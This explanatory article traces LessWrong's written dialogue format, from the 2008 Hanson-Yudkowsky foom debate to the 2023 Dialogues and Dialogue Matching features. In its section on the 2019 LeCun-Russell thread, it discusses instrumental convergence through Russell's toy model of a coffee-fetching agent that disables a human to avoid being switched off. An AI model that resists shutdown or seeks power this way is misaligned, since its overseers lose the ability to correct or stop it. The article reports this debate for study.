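# Written dialogues about AI alignment: the LessWrong format and how it has been used to work through disagreements

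## Written dialogues and the forum they come from

A written dialogue about AI alignment is a text exchange between a few named people, usually with differing views, that they publish as one piece. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People who work on it disagree about how hard it is and how much time remains to solve it. Since 2008, some of them have debated these questions in public, turn by turn, first on a blog that two of them shared and later on LessWrong, a forum that Lightcone Infrastructure runs.

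Experiments often don't settle these disputes, because the sharpest ones concern systems far more capable than any that existed at the time of the argument. Researchers can test the systems they have, but they then tend to disagree about what the results show. One person takes a well-behaved model as a sign that current training methods work. Another replies that a model less capable than its overseers could gain little by misbehaving, so its good behavior is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Pessimists add that nobody could repeat the decisive experiment, which is switching on a system able to overpower its makers.

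For years, people who disagreed about AI alignment had few established places to argue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem, was a small non-profit outside the universities, and its researchers published much of their thinking in blog posts. A forum also suits a subject whose basic terms are still disputed, because readers can object within hours and the author can answer them in the same place.

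### Posts, comments and votes

LessWrong has three kinds of text. A post is an essay, normally by one author. Each post has a comment thread below it, where any user can reply to the post or to another reply, so the discussion branches. A dialogue is a written conversation that anyone can read but that people can join only if a participant invites them.

Readers vote on the quality of posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Upvoting a piece means, roughly, that the reader wants to see more like it on the site. Pieces with more karma appear higher up and so get more attention, and an author's votes gain weight as their karma grows.

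With a single score, though, a reader who finds a comment careful but wrong has to choose which judgement to express. By late June 2022 LessWrong had therefore added a separate agreement vote to all new comment threads, which affects neither a comment's position nor its author's karma. david_reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting*, proposed the same for the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, to separate liking a contribution from agreeing with it. He also noted mixed reviews. One LessWrong user, faced with plus eight for karma and minus nine for agreement, complained that he could not compare the numbers without knowing how many people had cast each vote. Others expected the two scores to diverge only in unusual cases, such as a well-made argument for an unpopular view, but such arguments come up often in alignment disputes.

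### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

LessWrong opened in 2009, but the practice of arguing in alternating posts is slightly older. In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute later named MIRI, shared a blog called Overcoming Bias. Through November and December they argued there about whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". They answered each other's posts with posts of their own, and both replied in the comments. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

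Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to "take over the world". Hanson asked whether anyone would invest in it. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the first mouse and a working hypertext system in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and a few key insights in one place do not get far. He then asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better than UberTool.

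Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had never closed, because better software helped the team but didn't change the brains that designed it. He saw the same pattern throughout history. Natural selection produces cats without becoming much better at selecting, and human brains produce science without redesigning themselves. In each case, a fixed process does the improving. An AI able to rewrite its own source code would have no such fixed layer, and he expected that to break the historical trend.

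Yudkowsky explained the difference using compound interest. Someone who holds a bond and spends the returns gains a constant amount per year, so total returns follow a straight line, y = m·t. If they reinvest the returns, the rate of gain is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially, as y = e^(m·t). Human research already looks roughly exponential, even though the brains doing it don't change. If a system improves itself, Yudkowsky argued, its progress should either peter out, because each change yields too little to enable the next, or shoot upward over weeks or hours. He thought a moderate pace was unlikely because diminishing returns would have to balance the feedback almost exactly.

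Hanson doubted that the power to change oneself brings the wisdom to do it usefully. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation because it was new and untested, whereas his own tools came from the economics of growth and thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades. To test the theory, Hanson reasoned that if changes to the improving process matter most, the great accelerations in human history should follow from inventions such as writing and science. But he thought writing was a poor explanation of farming, since few early farmers could write and what people wrote did little for the crops. Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive such predictions and that the matter was more complicated. This is a weakness in his side of the exchange, because a theory that fits the whole history of life but makes few specific predictions is hard to test.

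Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought this would happen across a whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers improving together. He also thought the first such minds were slightly more likely to be emulations (scanned human brains running on computers) than programs written by hand.

### Who predicted better

The central forecasts were too open-ended to check, so later readers turned to the side predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post, goes through the book claim by claim and compares how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by the following fifteen years. The clearer cases came out as follows.

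| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, a good route to AI? | Promising | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
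| Do improvements in one AI project carry over to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Hardware and accumulated content | Algorithms | Hanson |

The overall verdict was that Hanson "probably does a little better", though the result could range from a draw to a clear win depending on how one weighs the questions. That verdict depends heavily on the last row. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the day, perhaps even one from 1996, though he called this a rough estimate without numbers behind it. Between 2012 and 2020, by the post's figures, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on it. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky argued that progress needs so much hardware because researchers are not clever enough to do without it.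 That may be true, but a claim about what is possible in principle gave readers in 2008 little help in predicting what would happen.

Other questions were hard to score. Hanson held that an AI would need the vast store of knowledge humanity has built up, while Yudkowsky held that a good enough design could skip most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this supported his view. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly without such knowledge. Language models such as GPT-4, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, were later evidence for Hanson's view.

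Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3, a language model with a simple design and a wide range of abilities, showed he was right and Hanson was wrong. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book for the passage he seemed to have in mind found no clear prediction of such a model.

Readers also contested the scoring. One commenter thought *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. A later reviewer was harsher, and suggested that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out once the evidence is in, it was perhaps closer to astrology than to forecasting. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives more weight to the row on emulations. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's picture less relevant overall, and the alignment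 researcher Paul Christiano has taken over the case for gradual change.

These judgements are compatible, because Hanson could have been right about how AI development would spread and wrong about what kind of mind it would produce. The tally does not answer the question the two men started from, which was whether one system could improve itself so quickly that no one else could keep up. It stops in 2023, and AI systems have since taken on part of the work of AI research, which bears on that question more directly than anything in the table.

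### Cruxes and how to look for them

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes searching 700 pages for clear predictions as painful. Neither debater had specified in advance which observations would count against his position. Later alignment discussions have terms for this, many of them from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's view on the question in dispute. A double crux is a crux that both sides share, and the term also refers to the method of looking for one. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2016) explains the conditions using a dispute about whether pupils should wear uniforms. The two people look for a second claim they also disagree about, for instance that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter of uniforms must be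 ready to change their mind on learning that this claim is false, and the opponent must be ready to do so on learning that it is true. Once they find such a claim, they still disagree, but they agree on what evidence would settle the dispute. If the claim is itself hard to check, they look for a further claim that it depends on.

Operationalisation comes before any of this. It means restating a vague question so that an observation could settle it. Sabien advises defining terms, attaching numbers where possible and picking particular cases. For example, whether Steve should have said hello at the lift yesterday is easier to discuss than whether he should be more sociable. Some disagreements disappear at this step. In November 2008 Hanson wrote about "unfriendly" innovations, meaning ones that let a single competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe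 a system's goals, so a supremely powerful mind that harmed nobody could count as friendly. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on Hanson's list.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to bring explosive growth. Their larger dispute, which remained, was over whether that growth would stay inside one system or spread through the economy. This depended partly on whether one AI system could readily use what another had learned. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as designs in earlier technologies had, and systems to share what they learned as a result. Yudkowsky expected each system's gains to stay within that system, because the designs researchers presented at AI conferences were incompatible.

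This belief can be operationalised as the question of whether, by some agreed year, engineers routinely build one system with trained parts from another. By 2023 they did, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out. It is less clear whether the belief was a double crux. Yudkowsky called the difficulty of sharing "another localizing force", an extra reason on top of the self-improvement loop, so he could have given up that reason and kept his view.

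Finding a claim that both sides' views depend on can take a long time. *Training Regime Day 9 Double Crux* reports that CFAR instructors said they had always found one when they looked, though it sometimes took more than five hours. But these instructors teach the method, and their partners had presumably agreed to try it, whereas strangers in a comment thread rarely spend that long talking to each other.

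Long exchanges came back in late 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky and others argued with Christiano, Richard Ngo and other researchers about how hard alignment is. In October 2023 LessWrong launched Dialogues, a feature that lets any user invite others to write an exchange together and publish it on the site.

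## How a LessWrong dialogue is set up, written and published

LessWrong's dialogue feature began as a response to the 2021 MIRI conversations. The participants had mostly typed on Discord, a chat service, and the site's team then had to fit the text into an editor meant for essays. Ruby (2023), a member of the team, called this a "laborious process" in *[New LW Feature] “Debates”* and announced a replacement. People could argue on LessWrong itself, either in private, with time to edit before publishing, or live in front of readers. Readers could comment on individual replies, and the front page would show how many replies had appeared since their last visit. The team planned to arrange a few debates first and perhaps open the feature to other users later.

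Ruby announced the debate feature on 1 April 2023. It was real, but some readers assumed it was a joke. An April Fool's post, *A confession about the LessWrong team*, probably added to the confusion by crediting AI systems with building the feature in 72 seconds. Ruby used the announcement to try the feature with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+. They discussed AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge see the flaws in each side's case.

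Ruby told Claude+ to be optimistic about the proposal and GPT-4 to be pessimistic. Within a few turns, Claude+ agreed that human judges could not oversee advanced AI alone and called GPT-4's arguments "very persuasive". Ruby found this suspiciously quick. The exchange showed readers how a debate would look on the page, but it was a poor test of how the feature would work for people who really disagree, because Ruby had assigned the models their sides.

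Some readers disliked the name "debate". One argued that debates split people into camps and get them thinking about winning, and that a comment thread would work better. Someone defending the feature replied that the aim was closer to the opposite, a public conversation that everyone in it had agreed to beforehand, without votes on individual replies so that it would not turn into a popularity contest. They were open to a better word, and the commenters soon settled on "dialogue". LessWrong opened the feature to all users under that name in October 2023, following much of the April plan. The largest change was that users no longer needed the team to arrange a conversation for them.

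### Inviting a partner

The team explained the procedure in its launch post, *Announcing Dialogues*. A user clicked "New Dialogue" in the site's menu, gave the piece a title and named the people to invite. Those people received a notification, and the dialogue appeared among their drafts. The team asked users to invite only people who had already agreed to take part.

Most of the advice on getting that agreement came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. He suggested that people pick a topic they are curious about, think of a friend, colleague or author to discuss it with, and send that person a private message. He also recommended raising the possibility of publication early, because many people will spend hours on a conversation only if it leads to a public text. He would open by summarising a past disagreement if he knew the person well, or by asking questions if he knew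 them less well.

The launch post also had a thread where users could advertise topics. Habryka listed several, including "the basic case for AI X-risk", meaning the argument that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Another user replied that most recent findings concern systems less capable than people, and offered to explain why they thought such findings had little bearing on that argument. Habryka completed the arrangement in the third comment, saying he would send an invitation and asking for an opening statement.

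The same user added that the dialogue would work better if the two sides didn't start too far apart. This is a sensible preference for one conversation, but if many users share it, the feature will produce more discussions between people who mostly agree than between those who disagree most.

Others in the thread had no position to defend and offered to interview people who found it hard to write a post alone. The team provided a private form for people who did not want to list questions in public and offered to find partners for them by hand.

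### Writing in the shared editor

The editor works much like a shared Google document. All participants can write at once, and each sees the others' text as they type. The EA Forum later adopted the same software. There, each participant has a drafting box with their name on it, and submitting a reply moves it up into the conversation.

This lets people start replying before the other person has finished. If Alice is halfway through a paragraph and Bob already sees where it is going, he can begin his answer immediately. The etiquette in *Announcing Dialogues* allows this as long as he lets Alice post first. The team compared this to conversations in which people interrupt each other freely. Bob can respond while the thought is fresh, and Alice can see his objection as he types it and address it before she posts.

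Participants can also write at different times, though Habryka had the best experiences when both were online at the same time. He found that people then responded more closely to each other's doubts and confusions.

Participants can freely revise their own replies. If they change or cut something their partner wrote, the editor turns the change into a suggestion, which takes effect only if the partner accepts it. They can also agree to remove things, and the team expected them to cut remarks about dinner plans or whether to change the subject.

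A published dialogue is therefore an edited text rather than a transcript. If Alice drops a weak argument after watching Bob draft a reply to it, the finished page may contain neither the argument nor the reply. Much of the persuading may happen in drafts that readers never see, so published dialogues may be incomplete evidence of how people change their minds.

The other rules of etiquette are mostly about not wasting a partner's time. Whoever starts the dialogue should open with a position or some questions. Anyone who goes silent for more than a day should tell the other person when to expect a reply, or that they no longer want to continue. The team offered all of this as provisional advice because it had run only about ten dialogues at the time.

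### Publishing

Habryka advised publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and continuing afterwards if the conversation was worth it. This keeps the first version short and lets the participants find out whether anyone likes it before they put in more hours. He was willing to set aside five to ten hours for a good dialogue with a partner whose work he knew. Readers can subscribe to new replies, and at launch each new reply also returned the dialogue to a "recent dialogues" section on the front page.

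Because the participants can continue after publication, they have the chance to take up an objection from the comment thread in their next exchange.

Habryka had been using the dialogue editor for private conversations that he didn't intend to publish, so any count of published dialogues will miss part of the feature's use.

### Dialogue Matching

Finding a willing partner with a good topic was still the hard part, and later in 2023 the team tried to automate it. *New LessWrong feature* introduced Dialogue Matching, a page where users tick the names of people they would like to dialogue with. Users can see that someone has ticked them only if they have ticked that person too.

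To help users choose a partner, the page shows each of them the people they have upvoted most over the previous 18 months. For each person, it also lists how often the user agreed or disagreed with them, the topics they comment on most, and which of their posts the user read most recently. Because LessWrong separates upvotes from agreement votes, users can look for someone whose comments they often upvote but disagree with, who is probably a good partner for a dialogue.

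When two people tick each other, the site gives both a short form asking for topic ideas and format preferences. It then creates a dialogue that summarises their answers and suggests what to do next. At first, most of the suggested topics came from a poll in which users voted on which disagreements they wanted to see debated and stated their own views. Ben Pace, who helped build the matching page, had posted the poll on 7 November 2023, according to LessWrong's *Dialogue format* listing, and it attracted 129 comments. Because the poll recorded users' views, the site could in principle find two people who disagreed on a question.

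The developer who led the project thought that many important conversations were not happening simply because nobody had introduced the right people, and compared this to conferences, where small hallway conversations are often worth more than the talks. A good host knows whom to introduce to whom, and the site's records of votes and comments might let software make some of these introductions for a much larger group.

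### Objections to the matching page

The team had to decide how much the page could reveal from those records. It regarded public comments and reactions as fair to use, and it generally did not look at individual votes unless it suspected abuse. It wanted to decide the cases in between one at a time. For example, it thought that telling two users they frequently upvote each other would reveal too much.

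A harder case was an idea for making matches more likely by showing users a selection of names that included some of the people who had ticked them. The team considered this acceptable if seeing a name multiplied the odds that this person had ticked the user by no more than about five (a 5:1 update). If a user's initial estimate was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, a 5:1 update would raise the odds to 5 to 19, or about 21%. The user would have a hint but still couldn't be confident.

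The limit holds only if the user gets a single selection. If they could reload the page and draw again, seeing the same name in two independent selections would multiply the odds by 25. The team therefore sketched a method that would give the same result after every refresh, but it had not built the feature when it described the idea.

One commenter objected to judging such cases individually. They cited research in which outsiders had extracted private information from data that seemed safe, including a study that identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings from 500,000 Netflix subscribers. The commenter argued that the team would eventually overlook something, however careful it was, so it should use only public data or data that users had agreed to share.

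The lead developer replied that even the worst leak would be small, because a user could learn only who had ticked them, and that a small team had more urgent things to do than defend such information against a determined attacker. Another reply compared the problem to choosing software libraries, where developers also have to judge security risks case by case. The commenter answered that a website needs libraries to run but can easily run without using private data in this way.

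A different user then reported what looked like an actual leak. They had been notified that someone new was interested in a dialogue with them, and the matching page marked only one of the people they had voted for as recently active, which made that person the obvious candidate. The user also suggested that a script could check the page every minute and compare changes in activity with the times when notifications arrived.

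The team answered that notifications went out only once a week, which would stop the script from working, and that the interested person might be someone the user had rarely voted for. The weekly schedule is a good answer to the timing attack. The point about votes is weaker, because the user had already allowed for it and still thought the clue was much stronger than 5:1. Even the first critic agreed that the stakes were low, but the report supports that critic's general point that a site's developers will struggle to foresee every clue.

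Some users wanted less secrecy. One said that only the fear of annoying a potential partner stopped them from sending a message, and that an anonymous notification was more annoying than a message because it gave no name or reason. Another suggested letting users choose to reveal themselves to the people they had ticked. The team said this would be easy to build but was unsure how it would change the experience, and asked users who wanted it to vote for the suggestion.

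Some users also complained that they had to choose a partner before knowing what the two of them would discuss. One commenter proposed starting with a public list of topics, where people could find partners interested in the same one. Another was happy to talk to almost anyone who brought a topic, but didn't want to tick any names because they had nothing particular to ask. They suggested two levels of interest, with a match requiring at least one of the pair to be enthusiastic.

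The most awkward objection came from a user who would never message their top suggested matches, because all of them were far more knowledgeable and the user feared distracting them from useful alignment research. The page makes this problem likely because it ranks people by upvotes, which favors authors whom many others also admire and who have the least time to spare. In the discussion under the announcement, the team promised to fix a bug that let users match with themselves, but did not reply on this point or on choosing topics first.

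### Uptake since 2023

The LessWrong team linked to five finished dialogues when it launched the feature. One had six participants and discussed Thomas Kwa's experience doing research at MIRI. Another was an interview with Joseph Bloom about why he chose alignment over biology, and the rest covered topics such as deliberate practice and how thoroughly to investigate a claim. Team members took part in all five, so the dialogues show what the format could do but give little evidence of demand from outside the team.

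Organised events also produced dialogues. *Online Dialogues Party*, an invitation to an online gathering on 5 November 2023, reported that an earlier in-person event with 10 to 15 people had led to six published dialogues. The participants brainstormed topics together and then chose conversations from them, which let them find a partner and a subject in one afternoon or evening.

The EA Forum added the feature on 21 November 2023, at the start of a week of debates about where to donate. Users could advertise for someone to challenge a view, for instance that a certain charity fund was the best choice for global health. The forum's staff warned that they might remove the feature if few people used it.

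LessWrong's yearly user survey gives a rough idea of how far the feature had spread by then. *2023 Survey Results* (2024), published that February, covered 558 responses. Of the 389 people who answered a question about which site features they already knew how to use, only about 20% knew how to start a dialogue, even though the "New Dialogue" button was directly below the one for new posts.

That figure measures awareness among readers in general, so it is a weak guide to how many people wanted to write dialogues. About two fifths of the survey's respondents had never posted or commented on LessWrong, so they had little reason to learn how the button worked. The feature was also only a few months old. Still, widespread unfamiliarity is a bigger problem for a tool that needs two willing people than for an ordinary editor.

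Starting a dialogue later became less straightforward. By March 2024, according to a user's comment under the launch announcement, people had to visit another user's profile and click "Dialogue". A later comment directed them to a separate page for dialogues.

LessWrong does not appear to have published a count of dialogues by year. Its *Dialogue format* listing contained 58 posts in about late 2025, but this is a poor substitute because the listing includes announcements, single-author stories and pieces written long before the feature existed, and omits some dialogues that nobody tagged. The team also does not seem to have publicly assessed how the feature turned out, and it is unclear whether Dialogue Matching still works in 2026.

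In 2026 the LessWrong team moved new posts to a new editor and left existing posts and drafts on the old one, as it explained in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. When the team first offered the new editor as an experiment, one of its reasons was to be able to prevent the corruption that had sometimes affected shared documents. Dialogues depend on shared documents more than any other kind of text on the site, but it isn't clear which editor a new dialogue would use.

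The same announcement introduced stricter rules on text written by language models. Authors must now put such text in a marked block that names the model, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. The team was concerned because readers take a statement as evidence of what its author believes. A reader who asks why the author is so confident has been misled if the author turns out not to hold the view. In a dialogue, the partner is likely to ask that question in the next reply. Under the new rules, most of Ruby's first debate in 2023 would have to appear in marked blocks, because GPT-4 and Claude+ wrote almost all the arguments.

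## What a dialogue can do that an essay or a comment thread cannot

Habryka had wanted a debate feature for years before LessWrong built one. He explained why on the podcast *The Filan Cabinet* in 2023, about two months before Ruby's announcement. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how the feature would differ from the long exchanges that two users sometimes have in the comments. Habryka answered that people in a comment thread are often responding to the internet (*Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript*). He compared them to presidential candidates, who pick apart each other's points for an audience and have no interest in changing each other's minds.

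Supporters claim several other advantages for dialogues, mostly based on their own experience building or using the feature. A comment thread can match some of these advantages if its participants put in enough effort.

### Writing for one person

An essayist has to guess what readers already know and which objections they will raise. A cautious one answers every objection, so most readers have to read replies to objections they would never have raised. Someone writing to a known partner can skip what the partner accepts and focus on what the partner doubts. *Announcing Dialogues* gives this as one reason dialogues feel easier to write than posts.

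Habryka thought dialogues would differ from comment threads mainly because readers would not vote on individual replies. *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a LessWrong post about why people avoid the site and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, lists the feeling of losing a debate when the other person gets more upvotes. The list is speculative, but votes on each reply would plausibly make people reluctant to concede a point.

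Comment threads also put pressure on authors to reply, because anyone can ask a question and an author who ignores it may look as if they have no answer. One LessWrong commenter, citing conversations with Yudkowsky, reported that feeling obliged to reply was the main reason Yudkowsky had stopped engaging with the site. In a dialogue, he would owe replies only to people he had agreed to talk to.

An essayist can get some of the same benefit by addressing a post to a named opponent, who answers with another post, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008. In the forum discussion *Why don't long running conversations happen on LessWrong*, one user said the site's great conversations had taken this form, and a moderator recommended it. However, each turn then takes as much work as a post.

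Comment threads are also less anonymous than the comparison with presidential debates suggests. Habryka said that many regular users know and respect each other's posts, which makes them curious about each other's objections, and he refused to hide usernames on new comments for this reason. He also remembered reading a LessWrong thread as a teenager in which a commenter admitted to being wrong after two rounds of evidence. This surprised him so much that he messaged a friend in capital letters. Comment threads can therefore produce the behavior he wanted, and a published dialogue still has an audience and a karma score.

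### Unfinished thoughts

*New LessWrong feature* claims that some valuable material can only come out in a dialogue. Someone who has been puzzling over a question about AI may be far from ready to give an orderly talk on it, and may not have time to prepare one. They can still talk it through with a friend, whose questions help put their thoughts in order.

Habryka told Filan that writing down what you would have said to explain an idea aloud usually produces a pretty good essay, though it loses the gestures and the whiteboard. He guessed that about 90% of learning to write essays comes from conversation.

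If he is right, a dialogue can also serve as the first draft of an essay. Two writers on the EA Forum recorded a conversation, gave the transcript to a language model and then heavily revised the result. They published the article and kept the transcript private. Readers got a more orderly text but could not tell which writer had started with which view.

An essay followed by comments is poorly suited to unfinished thoughts, because the author has to produce something publishable before anyone can help. LessWrong's short posts, which are held to a lower standard, partly solve this. In the discussion of long-running conversations, one user wondered whether there was room for something between a comment and a post, for people who had a substantial reply but found writing a post daunting, though the user wasn't sure how it would work. A turn in a dialogue comes close to this.

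### Misreadings and skipped steps

The main benefit of having both people online at once is that one can quickly correct the other's misreading, before it does much damage. If the correction comes a day later, the person who misread may already have written several paragraphs that depend on the mistake. In a comment thread, a correction comes within a minute only by chance.

Sometimes nobody replies with a correction. One user had often spent time writing comments that a post's author had asked for, and got no reply. Another stopped replying when it was convenient because they worried about seeming to always want the last word.

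Even a prompt correction in a comment thread may reach few people. The moderator's gut feeling was that a thread loses roughly half its readers with each level of replies, which would leave about one in 64 six levels down. Many of the others will miss a correction made there and leave with the misreading. Readers also give up on long dialogues, but a dialogue at least has the correction on the main page, directly below the mistake.

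Experts also leave out steps that have become obvious to them. In the launch thread of *Announcing Dialogues*, Habryka said he had found it valuable to go through the basic case for AI risk slowly, referring little to existing explanations and trying to state the exact mechanisms. If he says that an advanced AI would seek power, a partner can ask what goal it would have and what it would do first, then wait for the answer before objecting.

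Unlike an essay's author, a dialogue partner has agreed to answer questions. A commenter can ask the same questions, and an essay with comments works just as well as long as the author keeps answering. The person who started the discussion of long-running conversations tried to make a similar commitment, pledging to respond to every comment for a month, but soon added that some weren't worth a response.

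### The 2019 exchange on instrumental convergence

Supporters also expect dialogues to show readers where two people's views diverge. In a dialogue, the opponent states the opposing view, whereas an essay presents it as the author understands it. A comment thread can also let opponents state their own views and show where they diverge, particularly if someone keeps track of the argument. One participant did this in a Facebook thread from September 2019, which makes that thread a good test.

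Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an AI reason to seek power and resist being shut down. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* later republished the exchange on LessWrong.

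Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported Olds with a toy model. An agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent's best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the agent off with probability p. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected payoff is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1, so it should press whenever p is above zero. If pressing also reduces the payoff by c, the agent should press only when p is greater than c.

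Most of the disagreement was about the value of c, although nobody in the thread wrote c down. Russell's model sets it to zero. Zador thought it would be high in practice because people would retaliate, perhaps with robots built to protect them. LeCun thought designers would make it high by adding safeguards to the objective, and would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to. Russell replied that people already build machines with the wrong objectives, such as social media systems that maximise clicks.

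The open format helped here because Olds was not one of the well-known researchers, and a closed dialogue between LeCun and Russell might have begun without his question. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, then asked LeCun to answer Russell's point, and LeCun gave five replies.

Bengio later summarised both sides. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. Zador agreed with much of this and said the alignment problem was unsolved. LeCun corrected Bengio on one point, saying that AI systems built to stop rogue AIs would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other machines.

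Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought everyone accepted. Nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when problems appear. He suggested that the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. This was a good candidate for a crux, and a public comment thread was enough to find it.

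Russell did not respond to it in the republished thread. Bengio did, in the thread's final reply. He argued that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to correct the objective.

Other points got lost earlier in the exchange. Russell called someone's proposed solution terrifying and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. LeCun said he couldn't tell whether Russell meant his comment or Zador's, then defended his own list. Russell never said whom he meant, and Bengio had to guess Russell's view of defensive robots from the joke.

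Nobody answered LeCun's first reply, that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, or his point that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. Russell did not respond when Zador compared killing humans to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a valid but unnatural answer. LeCun claimed that existential threats have to be designed, but when Russell asked whether anyone had "explicitly designed" climate change, LeCun never directly answered.

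LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said systems were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. This reasonably described most deployed systems in 2019, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that choose their own steps through long tasks on real computers.

A dialogue would probably have cleared up the confusion over the joke, and Russell would have had more reason to answer LeCun's list of agreements. The other points might still have gone unanswered, because LeCun made five arguments in one comment and a dialogue partner would also have had to choose among them.

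Some of the trouble had little to do with format. A researcher then working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence later reviewed the thread for LessWrong. He thought it lacked formal grounding, and that the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the range of objectives an agent might have. He did not think anyone had significantly changed their mind. A dialogue partner might have asked what "optimal" meant, but the theory needed to answer did not yet exist.

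The republished thread was still useful to readers. One called a Facebook thread a "terrible format for a public debate" but said this one helped them understand experts who weren't worried about alignment. Another noticed that both sides wanted safeguards but disagreed about whether ordinary development would produce them in time. Readers could see where the views diverged, but they had to work out much of this themselves.

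### One sequence or a branching tree

Commenters under the launch announcement raised the problem of dropped points almost immediately. One argued that in a single sequence of turns, if the first person makes several points and the second answers each at length, the replies grow until someone has to summarise or skip points. The commenter thought separate branches would keep each reply short and let people go deeper. Another user said that friends they had invited to dialogues found the lack of branches unappealing.

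Comment threads can be hard to follow even though they have branches. A participant in the discussion of long-running conversations described a comment that makes four claims and receives ten replies, some of which repeat the same objection. A newcomer has to read the whole tree to find out where the argument stands. *Web Discussions*, an essay on the software developer's blog Coding Horror, makes a similar complaint about Reddit. The developer had to read and collapse dozens of irrelevant tangents to learn the story behind one popular photograph.

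Another commenter pointed out that people often want to answer two branches with one reply, which a tree doesn't allow. They suggested a network of linked replies, but had never seen a better interface for one than a flat thread in which people quote earlier messages. The user who proposed branches then suggested a compromise of one main line and a few side branches that both participants agree to open. This seems the most promising version, because it keeps a main text for readers and lets participants discuss points the main line neglects.

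A single line of argument can also cover more than it seems to. On AXRP (2021), another podcast hosted by Filan, the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of two AI models debating a holiday destination. One suggests a place, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready. The first answers that the traveller can pay for a faster passport and still spend less than they would on the flight to the alternative. The judge learns about the passport, the fee and the price of the other flight from one line of argument.

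This works if each side answers the objection that matters most, but people in a written dialogue may instead answer the one they find easiest or the last one they read.

### Effort, credit and readability

One commenter thought dialogues earned too little karma for the effort they took and suggested letting readers vote on individual replies. Votes would also help readers skip to the best parts, but they would bring back the running score that Habryka wanted to remove.

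A frequent participant replied that his dialogues had all taken substantially less time than almost any of his posts. The first commenter looked up those dialogues, found that they had more karma than the ones he had been reading, and changed his mind. He added that the participant might find arguing unusually easy, since he himself needed a long time to work out the beliefs behind someone's words. Both accounts are plausible, because a dialogue saves the work of planning an essay but adds the work of understanding another person, and people differ in which they find harder.

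Supporters concede more on readability. The commenter who worried about karma also called dialogues less pleasant to read than posts, though often more valuable for helping a group reach true beliefs. A dialogue follows the order in which two people happened to think of things, and it can keep repetition that a writer would cut from an essay. Habryka's advice to publish after a few exchanges limits the length, but readers who only want the conclusion are still better off with an essay.

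### Arguing to win

The user who objected in April 2023 that debates divide people into camps also worried that readers would mistake the winner for the person who was right. Calling the format a "dialogue" put less emphasis on winning, but two people with public reputations can still turn a dialogue into a contest.

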